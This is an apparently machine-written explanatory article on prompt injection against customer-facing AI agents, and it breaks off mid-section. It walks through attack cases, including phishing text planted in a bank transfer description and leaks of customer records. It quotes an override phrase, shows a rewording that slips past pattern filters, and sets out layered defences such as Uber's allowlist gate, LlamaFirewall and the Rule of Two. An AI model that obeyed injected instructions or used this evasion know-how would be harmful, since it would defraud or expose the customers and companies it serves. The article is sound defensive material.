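# Prompt injection in customer-facing AI agents: layered gates and learning from logged attacks

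## What prompt injection is and how it reaches a customer-facing agent

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind modern chatbots. The attacker gets text into the model's input that makes the model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, put prompt injection first on its 2026 list of risks for such software, as it had in the two earlier editions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

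The attack matters more once the model can act. A customer-facing agent is an AI system that talks to a company's customers and can look up data or act through tools, which are other software the model can ask to run. Each such request, such as reading an order or issuing a refund, is a tool call. Even the agent's words can cost the company money, because a service agent's reply can authorise a concession or trigger an account action, as Zhang (2025) points out in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*. Some companies already route most of their support through these systems. The online bank bunq says its assistant, Finn, handles around 97% of user support activity, CX Today reported.

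In a March 2026 post on agent design, OpenAI compared an agent to a human support worker who acts for an employer while outsiders keep trying to mislead them. The comparison is only partly accurate, because a support worker can usually tell the manager's words from the caller's, while a language model has no dependable way to do so. Defenders disagree about how to respond. The main options are to screen text before the model reads it, limit what the agent can do, or train the model to resist injected instructions.

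### Why the model cannot reliably tell whose words it is reading

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are short chunks of characters, and writes its answer by repeatedly predicting the next token. The agent's software assembles the model's input, starting with the system prompt, in which the operator sets out the job and the rules, followed by the conversation so far and any records the agent has fetched. The model receives all of this as one sequence.

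Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and carelessly written software runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately so that the database never runs the text. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models may never have such a fix, because inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'". He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. A support agent with access to customer accounts fits this description well.

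Developers put special markers around the system prompt, the user's turns and the results of tool calls, and train the model to give the system prompt the most authority and to treat tool results as information only. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the model's internal activity reflects those labels. They wrapped identical web text in each kind of marker and trained a simple classifier to recognise the marker from the model's internal activity. Since the wording never varied, the classifier could learn only the marker's effect. Then they wrapped text from real users as a tool result. If the model relied on the markers, the classifier should have identified this text as tool output. Instead, across four models, it gave the text a 76% to 88% probability of being the user's and never more than a 20% probability of being a tool's.

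Ye and colleagues linked this to actual attacks in a second experiment. They kept one malicious command fixed, varied the framing around it in 212 ways, and ran 1,000 attempts on an agent whose task was to summarise web pages. The attack worked in 2% of attempts when the command registered least as user text and in 70% when it registered most. The models they probed had 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for the largest commercial systems. Still, the result gives some quantitative support to David C's argument that attackers can override the labels through their choice of wording.

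The term "prompt injection" came into use in September 2022. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, an early language model, was given a sentence to translate but instead obeyed an order inside it. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name by analogy with SQL injection. He initially hoped for an interface with separate slots for instructions and data, but by April 2023 he had added a note calling that extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current models.

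People often say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, as Willison (2024) complained. Jailbreaking targets the safety training that a model's developer gave it, while prompt injection targets an application. According to the definitions reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection requires trusted text from the application's developer and untrusted text from someone else in the same input. A single message can be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection. For example, a customer jailbreaks a shop's chatbot by coaxing it into explaining how to make a weapon, and injects it by talking it into a refund that the shop's rules forbid, which the model's safety training may not cover.

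### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the person talking to the agent types or sends the injected text. Indirect injection is hidden in content that the agent reads while working, such as a record, an email, a web page or a tool result. The customer is the attacker in a direct injection, and the company is usually the victim. An indirect injection often harms the customer instead, and the attacker may never have contacted the company. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect injection, assumes an attacker who has no direct access to the system prompt, the model's weights or the user's input, and who only needs to plant text where the agent will read it.

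Sources disagree about what counts as prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* counts only text from a third party, which excludes direct injection by the user. The OWASP definition that Infosecurity Magazine reports includes a legitimate user's input. Zhang studies only direct injection, because the customer's own text is the main channel into a service agent. A company that has to pay for bad refunds needs the broader definition, and it needs to check which definition a supplier uses before comparing figures.

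Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give a counterexample to treating the attack as "instructions hidden in data", as many defences do. An email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent should act on the approval if it is real, but if the sender made it up, acting on it is what the attacker wants. The words are the same in both cases. An agent that ignores all such claims will turn down legitimate refunds.

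To test how well detectors work from the text alone, they built 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in a single clause. In each pair, one email claimed that the assistant already had authorisation and the other did not. Two versions of Prompt Guard, a detector from Meta, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This was a hard test, arguably an unfair one, because neither email contained the sort of override phrase that such detectors learn to spot. But if prompt injection is defined by what the operator or user intended, then a false claim of approval counts, and a gate that reads only the email has no way to check whether approval was given.

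### The path of one request

Suppose a customer asks a bank why a payment failed. One question like that can require checks on the card, the account details, the balance and the transaction itself, as Anthropic notes in a case study of bunq. Along the way the text may pass through gates. A gate is a check outside the main model that can block, clean or flag text, and an input gate acts before the model reads it. A typical request goes like this:

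1. **Message.** The customer writes in the chat, sends an email, fills in a web form or uploads a file.
2. **Input gate.** A filter or a smaller model checks the message and may stop it.
3. **Model.** The main model receives the system prompt, the conversation and the new message, and works out what it needs.
4. **Retrieval.** The agent's software searches help articles, past tickets or customer records and adds what it finds to the model's input.
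5. **Tool call.** The model asks other software to do something, such as list the account's recent payments.
6. **Tool result.** The answer comes back and joins the input. The agent may go round steps 3 to 6 several times.
7. **Output gate.** A check on the draft reply can hold it back or strip parts of it.
8. **Reply.** The customer reads the answer.

Strangers can insert text at steps 1, 4 and 6. The list puts the input gate on the customer's message, so the gate covers only step 1.

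| Entry point | Who can write there | Does a gate on the customer's message cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chat or web form | The customer, or anyone posing as one | Yes |
| Email | Anyone who has the address | Yes, if the company runs the gate on email too |
| Uploaded file | Whoever wrote the file, who may be a stranger to the customer | Only if the gate reads the file's full text, including text a person would not see |
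| Transaction description | Anyone who sends the customer money | No |
| Help-centre comment | Any member of the public, where comments are open | No |
| Other tool results | Whoever controls the page or record that the tool reads | No |

*VeriGrey* (2026), a paper on testing agents, describes two more routes. Some agents keep a memory between sessions, so text from one conversation can influence a later one. Many also run third-party add-ons, and an attacker can plant instructions in them.

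Injection by email can resemble both direct and indirect injection. *MATRA* (2026), a method for mapping an agent's weak points, describes a malicious customer who emails a support agent an attachment with hidden instructions, hoping to extract other customers' booking records. The attacker is a customer, but the instructions are in a document, and the paper classes the attack as indirect. It rates the likelihood of the injection step as high even when the agent runs in a sandbox with no network access, because the agent's job is to process customer email. The rating is a scored judgement, not a measurement from live traffic. It is hard to dispute, though, because the sandbox may stop stolen records from leaving but doesn't stop the agent from reading the email.

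### A two-cent transfer to a bunq customer

The transaction description is the least obvious entry in the table. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test attack that their security company, Blue41, ran on the bank's assistant. The attacker only had to send the customer €0.02 with instructions in the description field. The instructions had no effect until the customer opened the banking app and asked the assistant something routine, such as to show recent transactions.

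To answer, the assistant fetched the customer's records, including the two-cent transfer, and passed them to the model. The model followed the instructions in the transfer's description and showed the customer a phishing message, a fake request from the bank to log in again. The message came from the bank's own assistant, inside the bank's own app, and could refer to the customer's real transactions, so it was less likely to raise suspicion than a strange email. The attacker needed no malware and no access to the customer's device. This was a controlled demonstration, and Blue41 and the bank later confirmed that their fixes worked.

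An input gate would have checked the customer's harmless question about recent transactions but never received the attacker's text. A check on tool calls would have found an ordinary look-up of the customer's own records, which the customer had asked for. A gate between the tool result and the model would have received the attacker's text, but would still have had to recognise it as an attack.

The bank's assistant already had guardrails, but they seem to have failed at that last part. Vissers and Van hamme do not say where on the path the guardrails sat, but they attribute the failure to the description, which looked like ordinary payment text when read on its own. They also show a detector catching a crude injection with high confidence, alongside a more careful injection that is hard to tell from real transaction data.

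An output gate might have stopped the attack by checking only the reply, without reading the description. A fairly simple rule can stop an assistant from asking customers for login details or sending them to outside links, and Blue41 recommends constraints of this kind. It also recommends withholding fields from the model when the task does not need them. That would help with many questions but less with this one, because customers who ask about recent payments often want to know what they were for.

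One demonstration proves that the route exists but doesn't show how often it works. Blue41 doesn't say how many versions failed before one succeeded. It also sells monitoring of agents' behaviour, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that filters need help from monitoring. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) reports a second case, in which the firm reached its own bank's assistant through an uploaded PDF and payment references.

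### Attempts, arrivals and successes

Figures about prompt injection are easy to misread because they may count attempted injections, injections that reach the model, or injections that succeed. Suppose a company's agent handles 1,000,000 conversations of one message each in a month, and 500 of the messages contain an injection. The input gate stops 400 of those. The other 100 reach the model, and 5 of them succeed, meaning that the attacker gets what they wanted.

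- **Incidence** is the number of injections that reach the model per stated number of conversations. Here it is 100 per million, or 1 in 10,000.
- **Miss rate** is the share of injections that a gate lets through: 100 of 500, or 20%.
- **False-block rate** is the share of legitimate messages that a gate blocks. If the gate also stopped 2,000 of the 999,500 genuine messages, the rate would be about 0.2%.
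- **Attack success rate** is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal: 5 of 500, or 1%.

A tester knows all these numbers because they planted the attacks. In live traffic, the company knows only about the attacks that were flagged. An injection that gets past the gate but doesn't change the model's behavior may go unnoticed, so a miss rate from production is always partly an estimate.

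The attack success rate causes the most trouble because it depends on which attempts are counted. In the invented month it was 1% of all attempts but 5% of those that reached the model. Testing the same model without a gate would probably give a rate closer to 5%, but not exactly 5%, because the attacks that get past a gate are unlikely to be a random sample. Zhang's benchmark has no gate and sends 100 attack scripts directly to five models with retrieval and tools switched off. Two of those models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, then score every first reply from 0 to 5, including their own, and a score of 4 or more counts as a success. An agent that promises a forbidden refund can therefore count as compromised even though no money moves. The benchmark is a reasonable way to compare models but a poor guide to what a company with gates and refund limits would lose.

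A gate's miss rate covers only the attacks that reach the gate. If the bank in the bunq case had run a perfect input gate on chat messages, the gate's miss rate would have been zero on the day the attack worked, because the attack did not pass through it. *INFUSE* addresses this by recording which route each injection came through, so that testers can calculate success rates for each route.

A success rate also depends on who is attacking, so a low rate against a fixed set of attacks doesn't show that an agent is safe. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant against a fixed set, which succeeded less than 1% of the time. When an automated red team, a program that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, reworked the false context in the attack messages, the rate rose to 96.7%.

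Public incident records include only successful attacks that somebody noticed and disclosed. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) drew on thousands of real-world incidents for its latest ranking, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to security teams working hard to block it, so that few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but recorded incidents would also be rare if few attackers were trying. Incident databases can't show which explanation is correct because they don't record how many attacks were attempted or how many reached an agent.

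## The case for screening messages before the model reads them

Input gates are appealing largely because they require no changes to the main model. A company that rents its model from a developer such as OpenAI has little control over how the model behaves under attack, but it can put a filter in front and keep that filter when it switches models. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate of this kind that protects customer-facing agents at Uber. One model checks messages for many agents, each of which has its own written list of permitted requests.

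Operators can also change a gate quickly. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that Google answers urgent threats with "point fixes", such as rules that block a particular pattern of text, because they take effect faster than it can retrain a model. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, say that any developer who can write a text pattern or a prompt can update Meta's open-source toolkit for guarding agents. A company that discovers a new attack could block its wording the same day. Careful operators take longer because a hasty rule can also block customers. Uber tests each change offline, has people review it, and then runs it in shadow mode, in which the gate records decisions on live traffic without enforcing them.

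Screening is fast, with Meta's smallest injection detector taking about 19 milliseconds per check. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* reports that the detector catches 88.7% of attacks in the company's own tests when set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages. Screening also makes attackers work harder. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) argues that layers of defense push them towards methods that need more resources or are easier to spot.

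None of these companies relies on gates alone. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* advises designers to expect some attacks to succeed. The case for gates is only that many attacks are crude and a company can block those cheaply.

### What each kind of gate reads, and what it misses

The simplest gates ignore meaning. A length limit rejects any message over a set size. Character normalisation rewrites the message in a standard character set and removes tricks such as zero-width spaces, which are invisible on screen, and homoglyphs, which are letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones. Sobolik and George recommend both measures in *LLM guardrails*. Normalisation stops few attacks by itself but makes later gates more reliable, because a rule that searches for the word "ignore" won't match if one letter is Cyrillic. Neither measure stops a short attack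 in plain English.

Pattern rules search the text for set phrases or character patterns. Developers usually write them as regular expressions, a notation for describing strings of characters. Typical targets are "ignore your previous instructions", and HTML tags or database commands in places where customers have no reason to type them. A rule is quick to write, and anyone can see why it fired, but it is also easy to get round. For example, "The guidance you were given earlier no longer applies" means much the same as the blocked phrase but shares almost no words with it. Sobolik and George concede that sophisticated attackers can often work out which patterns a static filter matches.

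A similarity gate can catch some reworded attacks. It converts the message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and measures how close it is to stored examples of attacks and legitimate requests. Uber tried this design and found it the fastest of the four it compared. But someone has to set the cut-off and keep a store of examples up to date for every agent, and the gate performed poorly on requests unlike any stored example.

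Small trained classifiers learn from a large collection of attacks and need no look-up. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, which comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters, labels each text benign or malicious. It reads only 512 tokens at a time, so Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends splitting longer texts and scanning the pieces in parallel. On Meta's test data, the larger version caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 21.2% for the original Prompt Guard. Meta credits a new training objective, which trains the model to give its highest scores to prompts that resemble known injections.

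A classifier can mistake a harmless message for an attack because the two are worded alike. One developer's model card, *Prompt Injection Guardrail*, reports that an early version of a small classifier rated this sentence as certain to be an attack: "Ignore my earlier question about Python and help me with JavaScript instead." A customer who has asked about the wrong order might write something similar. The developer found that public training sets contain almost no examples of people overriding their own earlier messages, and fixed the problem partly by adding 500 harmless examples, paired with attacks in nearly the same words. Classifiers also miss attacks that contain no suspicious phrase, such as the false claims of approval in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's emails.

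A language model can also act as a judge. The operator gives it the message and a description of the agent, and it answers allow or block. Unlike a pattern rule, it can interpret unfamiliar phrasing and assess whether the request fits the agent's job. However, it needs far more computing power, and an attacker can try to manipulate it through prompt injection too.

An allowlist describes what the agent is for, and the gate blocks everything else. Uber combines this approach with a judge model, which reads the list to screen messages. Writing an allowlist only requires describing the agent's job, which the company should already know, whereas writing a blocklist requires anticipating attacks. But an allowlist works poorly against attacks that look like permitted requests. A refund agent's allowlist has to include refund requests, so a customer's request fits the list even if the customer has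 invented a manager's approval.

### Why cheap gates usually come first

OpenAI's guidance for developers recommends a fast input check before the expensive part of the workflow begins. The same reasoning applies to the order of the gates. If a pattern rule blocks a message first, no judge model has to read it.

The saving is small, though, unless the first gate can also clear harmless messages without passing them to the judge. In the invented month used earlier, 500 of 1,000,000 messages contained an injection, so even a perfect pattern rule would leave the judge with 999,500 messages to read. Uber tested a hybrid that could clear harmless messages early. It immediately classified messages very close to a stored example, good or bad, and sent only the uncertain ones to a language model. The hybrid classified messages well, but Uber would have had to maintain both a store of examples and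 a language model, so it chose the language model alone.

The order also matters for practical reasons. Normalisation has to run before the pattern rules, which would otherwise miss disguised words. A length limit has to run before the slow gates, so that a few enormous messages can't tie them up.

### Tool results need a gate of their own

The attacker's text in the two-cent transfer to a bunq customer got past any check on the chat because it arrived in a payment record. Matsuzaki traces a similar attack step by step in *Securing AI agents*, written for Datadog, a monitoring company that sells a product for guarding agents. A user asked an agent to summarise a bug report on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the report contained an instruction to fetch a stored password-like secret and include it in the reply.

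Matsuzaki placed checks on the user's message, each tool call, each tool result and the final answer, then turned blocking off to see how far the attack would go. The user's message passed, as it should have, and so did the request to fetch the report. The checks first flagged the report's text when it came back, then the tool call for the secret, the secret returned by that call and the answer that contained it.

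The injected text in this demonstration was bluntly worded as a mandatory step, so the result shows little about how the product would handle text as ordinary-looking as that in the bunq attack. The six checks also added more than 10 seconds in total, at roughly 1.5 to 2.2 seconds each. Matsuzaki suggests that teams begin by checking tool results and the final answer, and add the other checks if the risk justifies the wait.

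A gate on tool results also needs access to the customer's request. Matsuzaki explains that in Amazon's managed agent service, a developer's check inside the tool-handling code receives the details of the current call but not the conversation. It can scan the returned text for something suspicious but can't determine whether fetching a secret makes sense when the user wanted a summary. Off-the-shelf detectors may not help much either. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a post from the software company Mozilla.ai, observes that developers train most of them on an agent's inputs and outputs rather than on what happens inside it.

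### Uber's Persona Guardrail

Uber gives an unusually detailed account of a gate that protects real customers' conversations. Pal and colleagues assume that the attacker is a customer who can send any number of messages and read every reply, but can't see the system prompt or tamper with the agent's tools, documents or memory. The attacker may try to extract or override the agent's instructions, make it break company policy, or use it for something outside its job, such as getting medical advice from a ride-booking assistant. The gate checks each customer message before the agent receives it and each reply before the customer does.

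Uber's gate can also block requests that aren't attacks in the usual sense, such as asking a ride-booking assistant for a poem, if the agent's owner wants it to. This is important when interpreting the results.

To write an agent's first allowlist, Uber has a language model read the agent's code, tools and system prompt and work out what customers can ask for. Uber then runs the gate in shadow mode and adds legitimate requests that the draft missed. Uber compared the similarity gate, the hybrid and the general language model with a fourth design, a classifier fine-tuned on examples from particular agents. The classifier did well on those agents but worse on new ones and on any agent whose job had changed, whereas a general language model needs only a new allowlist in those cases.

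#### Speed, missed attacks and blocked customers

Uber wanted nine out of ten checks to finish within 100 milliseconds. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't consistently meet that target because each request had to travel to another company's servers. Uber therefore compared five open-weight Qwen models on its own hardware, using messages for one representative agent.

| Model | Genuine requests approved | Out-of-scope requests approved | Attacks approved | Median time |
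|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (chosen) | 99–100% | 5% | 15% | 95 ms |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 96–99% | 1% | 7% | 150 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | 85–93% | 0% | 7% | 170 ms |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77–84% | 0.5% | 12% | 168 ms |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49–67% | 5% | 11% | 81 ms |

The model Uber chose let through more attacks than any other in the table. Uber picked it because it approved nearly every genuine request and was fast. It has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, which keeps the computation small.

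Its closest rival, Qwen3-VL-30B, missed about half as many attacks but blocked up to 4% of genuine requests. In the hypothetical month of a million messages, blocking 4% instead of 1% would stop about 30,000 more genuine messages. If 500 attacks arrived that month, missing 7% instead of 15% would catch about 40 more of them. Few companies would accept that trade-off for an agent that answers questions about rides, but it is less clearly bad for an agent that can send money.

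Uber later cut the time further. The gate produces only one token, allow or block, and about 93% of its input is the same for every request, so the servers can process that part once and reuse the result. On a single accelerator handling 5 to 50 requests a second, the median check took 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90% finished within about 61 milliseconds. At 30 requests a second, the slowest 1% took more than 100 milliseconds. These figures exclude network and application delays, and each exchange needs two checks, but the total is still far below the 1.5 seconds or more per check in Matsuzaki's demonstration.

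#### How the allowlist changed the error rates

To measure how much the list contributed, Pal and colleagues built a benchmark called PAGE. It contains 2,180 labelled messages, some from customers and some from agents, for four kinds of agent: office software, the workplace chat service Slack, banking and travel. Some messages are harmless, some are attacks and some are out of scope. A smaller set mixes a legitimate request with something the gate should refuse. The 288 hardest out-of-scope messages are sensible requests sent to the wrong agent, such as a hotel booking sent to the banking agent. Most of the attacks came from fill-in-the-blank templates, because the AI model that wrote much of the other material refused to write them.

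The comparison excluded the mixed messages, leaving 2,000. The judge model stayed the same, and only the description of the agent's job changed.

| What the judge model received | Wrongly approved (all messages it should block) | Attacks caught | Out-of-scope messages caught | Genuine messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 25.0% | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| Allowlist | 9.9% | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
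| Allowlist after one revision | 4.7% | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| Blocklist alone | 49.0% | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Allowlist and blocklist | 2.0% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

The blocklist failed because it described bad requests, and a hotel booking doesn't look bad, even when it's sent to a bank's agent. A general description of the agent's job didn't specify where that job ended, so the model could easily approve the booking. The allowlist gave the model specific permitted requests to compare each message with. Uber then reviewed the remaining mistakes and tightened entries that were too broad or unclear.

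A list revised to fix its mistakes on a benchmark will do better on that benchmark. Pal and colleagues checked for this by splitting PAGE in two, revising the list on one half and scoring it on the other. Wrong approvals still fell, from 11.0% to 4.8%. This is good evidence that the revision didn't just fit particular messages, but both halves came from the same templates and generators, so results could differ for attackers who write differently.

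The gains against prompt injection are much smaller than the overall gains. The percentages work out to 249 wrongly approved messages with the general description, of which 37 were attacks and 212 were out of scope. The first allowlist more than halved the missed attacks, to 16. The revision only reduced them to 15, so almost all of its improvement was in handling off-topic requests.

Adding the blocklist reduced missed attacks to 4, but more than doubled the share of genuine messages blocked. Pal and colleagues conclude that it isn't worth adding. That follows if all wrong approvals count equally, but a company that cares much more about stolen money than about unwanted poems could reasonably disagree. Uber maintains a shared blocklist of attack patterns for its production agents.

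Messages with mixed intentions were harder to score. The gate blocked 92.2% of them. Blocking is right when the second half of a message is an injected instruction, but a customer who adds an unrelated question to a valid one may get no answer to either.

#### Attackers who know the gate, and real traffic

Uber also had several AI models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, attack the gate with different amounts of inside knowledge, and let them retry after a failed attempt. Once they knew a gate existed, knowing which model ran it gave them no extra advantage. Knowing the exact wording of the allowlist helped most, but the gate still blocked more than 85% of the strongest attacker's attempts. In every other scenario it blocked at least 90%. However, the attacking models refused to write between 17% and 71% of their opening attacks, so a determined person might well do better.

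Pal and colleagues report that in production the gate blocks less than 1% of legitimate interactions and allows less than 2% of those it should block. Both figures are lower than on PAGE, probably because everyday traffic contains fewer deliberately difficult cases. Uber estimates them by having a stronger model label a sample of interactions without access to the gate's decisions. Reviewers then settle the cases where the gate and the stronger model disagree, and check some of those where they agree. They would find an attack that both models missed only if it was among the agreements they checked. The paper also gives no count of the attacks behind the 2% figure, so its precision is hard to judge.

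The gate also rejects prompts longer than 4,096 tokens before they reach the classifier. In a sample of 23,738 production prompts, 2.1% exceeded this limit. It is unclear whether the false-block rate includes them. If most came from genuine customers, the limit could be blocking more genuine customers than the classifier does.

Pal and colleagues did not test attacks that build up over several messages, indirect injection, or the tool calls an agent makes while working. The gate would not read a payment description like the one in the bunq attack, though its check on the reply might catch the phishing message. The reply check cannot stop a refund issued halfway through a task, because the money has gone by the time the reply is checked. Uber plans to add checks on whole conversations and on individual tool calls.

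### Meta's LlamaFirewall

LlamaFirewall runs some checks that Uber's gate does not. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe it as a last layer of defence and say Meta uses it in production. Its Prompt Guard 2 component scans user messages and outside text such as web pages. AlignmentCheck uses a larger language model to compare the agent's reasoning and actions with what the user asked for. CodeShield looks for security flaws in code that the agent writes, which matters less in customer service. Developers can add their own pattern rules and short prompts as extra scanners.

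Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* gives the example of a travel-planning agent that reads a review page containing a hidden comment. The comment tells the agent to summarise the user's chat history and send it to an outside site. If Prompt Guard flags the comment as an attack, the system drops the page. If not, AlignmentCheck should detect that the agent has stopped planning a trip and started collecting personal details, and halt it before any data leaves.

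Attacks on AgentDojo, a standard test environment for agents, succeeded 17.6% of the time without LlamaFirewall and 1.7% with it, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On a private Meta dataset, LlamaFirewall's AlignmentCheck component detected 83% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless cases, though Meta's researchers called it experimental. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Architecture* lists the component's compatibility with black-box models as a strength, which is a practical advantage for companies that rent their models.

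AlignmentCheck suits indirect injection better than direct injection because it judges the agent's actions against the user's request. When a dishonest customer asks for a forbidden refund and the agent starts to issue one, the agent is doing what the user wanted. Meta's table of risks lists only Prompt Guard and the pattern rules as defenses against direct attacks. A company worried about refund fraud would benefit more from a list like Uber's, which is used to judge requests against the agent's job.

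### Google's and Microsoft's layered designs

Google and Microsoft publish designs mainly for office assistants, which read a worker's emails and documents. The user is usually the victim of attacks on these assistants, so the designs focus on indirect injection. They still apply when a service agent reads other people's text.

Google's 2025 design for its Gemini assistant starts with classifiers that look for malicious instructions in emails and files. If only some of the material is malicious, the assistant can discard that part and answer from the rest instead of blocking the whole request. Google also surrounds the content with reminders telling the model to stick to the user's task. It strips suspicious links and refuses to load external images, which attackers can use to steal data. Risky actions, such as deleting calendar events, may need the user's confirmation. When a defence is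 triggered, the user gets a notice explaining why.

By April 2026, according to Gavish, Google was updating its fixed rules by changing their configuration, its classifiers by retraining them and its language-model checks by rewriting their instructions. Google tests an update by running simulated attacks on products such as Gmail with the defence on and then off. That is a sensible way to find out what each layer adds, but Gavish gives no figures from the tests.

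Microsoft (2025) separates probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Its detector, Prompt Shields, is a classifier trained on known attacks in several languages, and it is probabilistic. So is Spotlighting, which changes outside text so the model can tell it apart from instructions. It can put random markers around the text, insert a special character between words, or encode the whole passage in a form the model can decode. Microsoft says nobody yet knows how to detect indirect injection deterministically.

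Much of Microsoft's work in 2026 has gone into adding more places to check:

- **Email.** Microsoft's Defender software quarantines messages that it identifies as prompt injections, much as it does with phishing. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) reported in August that the feature was in preview, with general release due in early September. This could help support teams in particular, because outsiders can write to shared mailboxes and Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, can read them.
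- **Tool calls.** In Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, Defender can check each tool call and block it before it runs, according to Microsoft (2026).
- **The whole agent loop.** Microsoft Foundry, its platform for AI developers, offers checks on user input, tool calls, tool results and output. Microsoft's documentation lists the two tool checks as previews. An agent's own settings replace those of the underlying model, so a developer who configures only input and output checks leaves tool results unscanned.

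In June 2026 Microsoft also released the Agent Control Specification, an open standard with eight points at which a business can apply its rules. In the specification, Microsoft argues that classifiers often receive only isolated text, with no information about which tool is about to run or what data the agent has already handled. The specification treats a classifier's result as one piece of evidence alongside the tool's name, the conversation and any approvals. A rule can then forbid an email agent from writing to outside addresses, regardless of what text prompted the email.

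Microsoft warns that adding more checks causes delay, makes systems more complicated and occasionally blocks legitimate actions. It also designs its products assuming that some injections will get past every detector. For instance, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to approve the text and send it.

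## The case for limiting what the agent can do

Another group of security specialists starts from Microsoft's assumption that some injections will get past every detector. They argue that a company should decide in advance how much harm a completely fooled agent could do, then enforce that limit with permissions the model can't change. A customer may talk the model into requesting a $5,000 refund, but payment software with a $100 limit will still reject it.

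Advocates of limiting what the agent can do object to relying on filters because a filter can only estimate whether a message is an attack. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is suspicious of products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security that is "very much a failing grade". Attackers can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, 14 attempts would give them a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since a wording that fails once will often fail again, but an attacker who reads the replies can also learn from each failure.

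David C reaches a similar conclusion from his comparison with SQL injection. Because language models have no equivalent of parameterised queries, he tells designers to assume the worst case, that an attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. He wants them to constrain the agent with deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary software that doesn't rely on a model's judgement. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, the task may not suit a language model. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after companies had built databases into many websites without protecting them, and he fears companies will repeat the mistake with AI.

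He also recommends a simple rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent answering a signed-in customer could then do only what the customer may already do, such as view their own orders. The rule is harder to apply when the agent reads a stranger's text halfway through a customer's task. If the rule were applied literally, an agent that read a stranger's payment description would lose access to the customer account it was discussing.

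Willison's standard suits attacks in which one success exposes a whole customer database. It seems too strict for attacks that win a $30 refund, since a shop can absorb a few of those. But the loss stays at $30 only if something caps it, so even a company that is content with a 95% filter also needs limits on what the agent can do.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can read an attacker's text, fetch the private data and send it to the attacker. Even loading an image or offering a link can carry data out. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such attacks, and writes that the vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route the data took out, so they didn't have to stop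 the model from following the attacker's instructions.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from stolen data to harmful actions. It names three properties:

- **A:** the agent processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change something or communicate externally.

Meta says that until detection becomes reliable, an agent should have no more than two of these in one session. An agent that needs all three should have supervision from a person or another reliable check.

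A customer-facing agent can't avoid untrusted input, because its customers are strangers, and it is of little use without access to private data or sensitive systems. Designers must therefore limit its ability to change data or communicate externally. Meta's example is a public travel assistant that searches the web and holds travellers' private details. It asks a person to confirm every booking or deposit, and it opens only web addresses that came from trusted sources, never ones it composed itself.

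The traveller can give that confirmation because the likely attacker is somebody else, such as the author of a malicious web page. In a direct injection, the customer is the attacker and will confirm a fraudulent refund, so the approval has to come from an employee or from a rule in the company's systems. Meta also concedes that people sometimes confirm without reading.

### Customer records from a Copilot Studio agent

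In 2025, Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, showed how an agent with too much access can leak customer records. It replicated a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio and that Microsoft had published as an example. Zenity then connected the replica to a test environment of the customer-records system Salesforce and attacked it. *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that the agent revealed its internal knowledge and tools, then gave out complete customer records, all without needing human approval.

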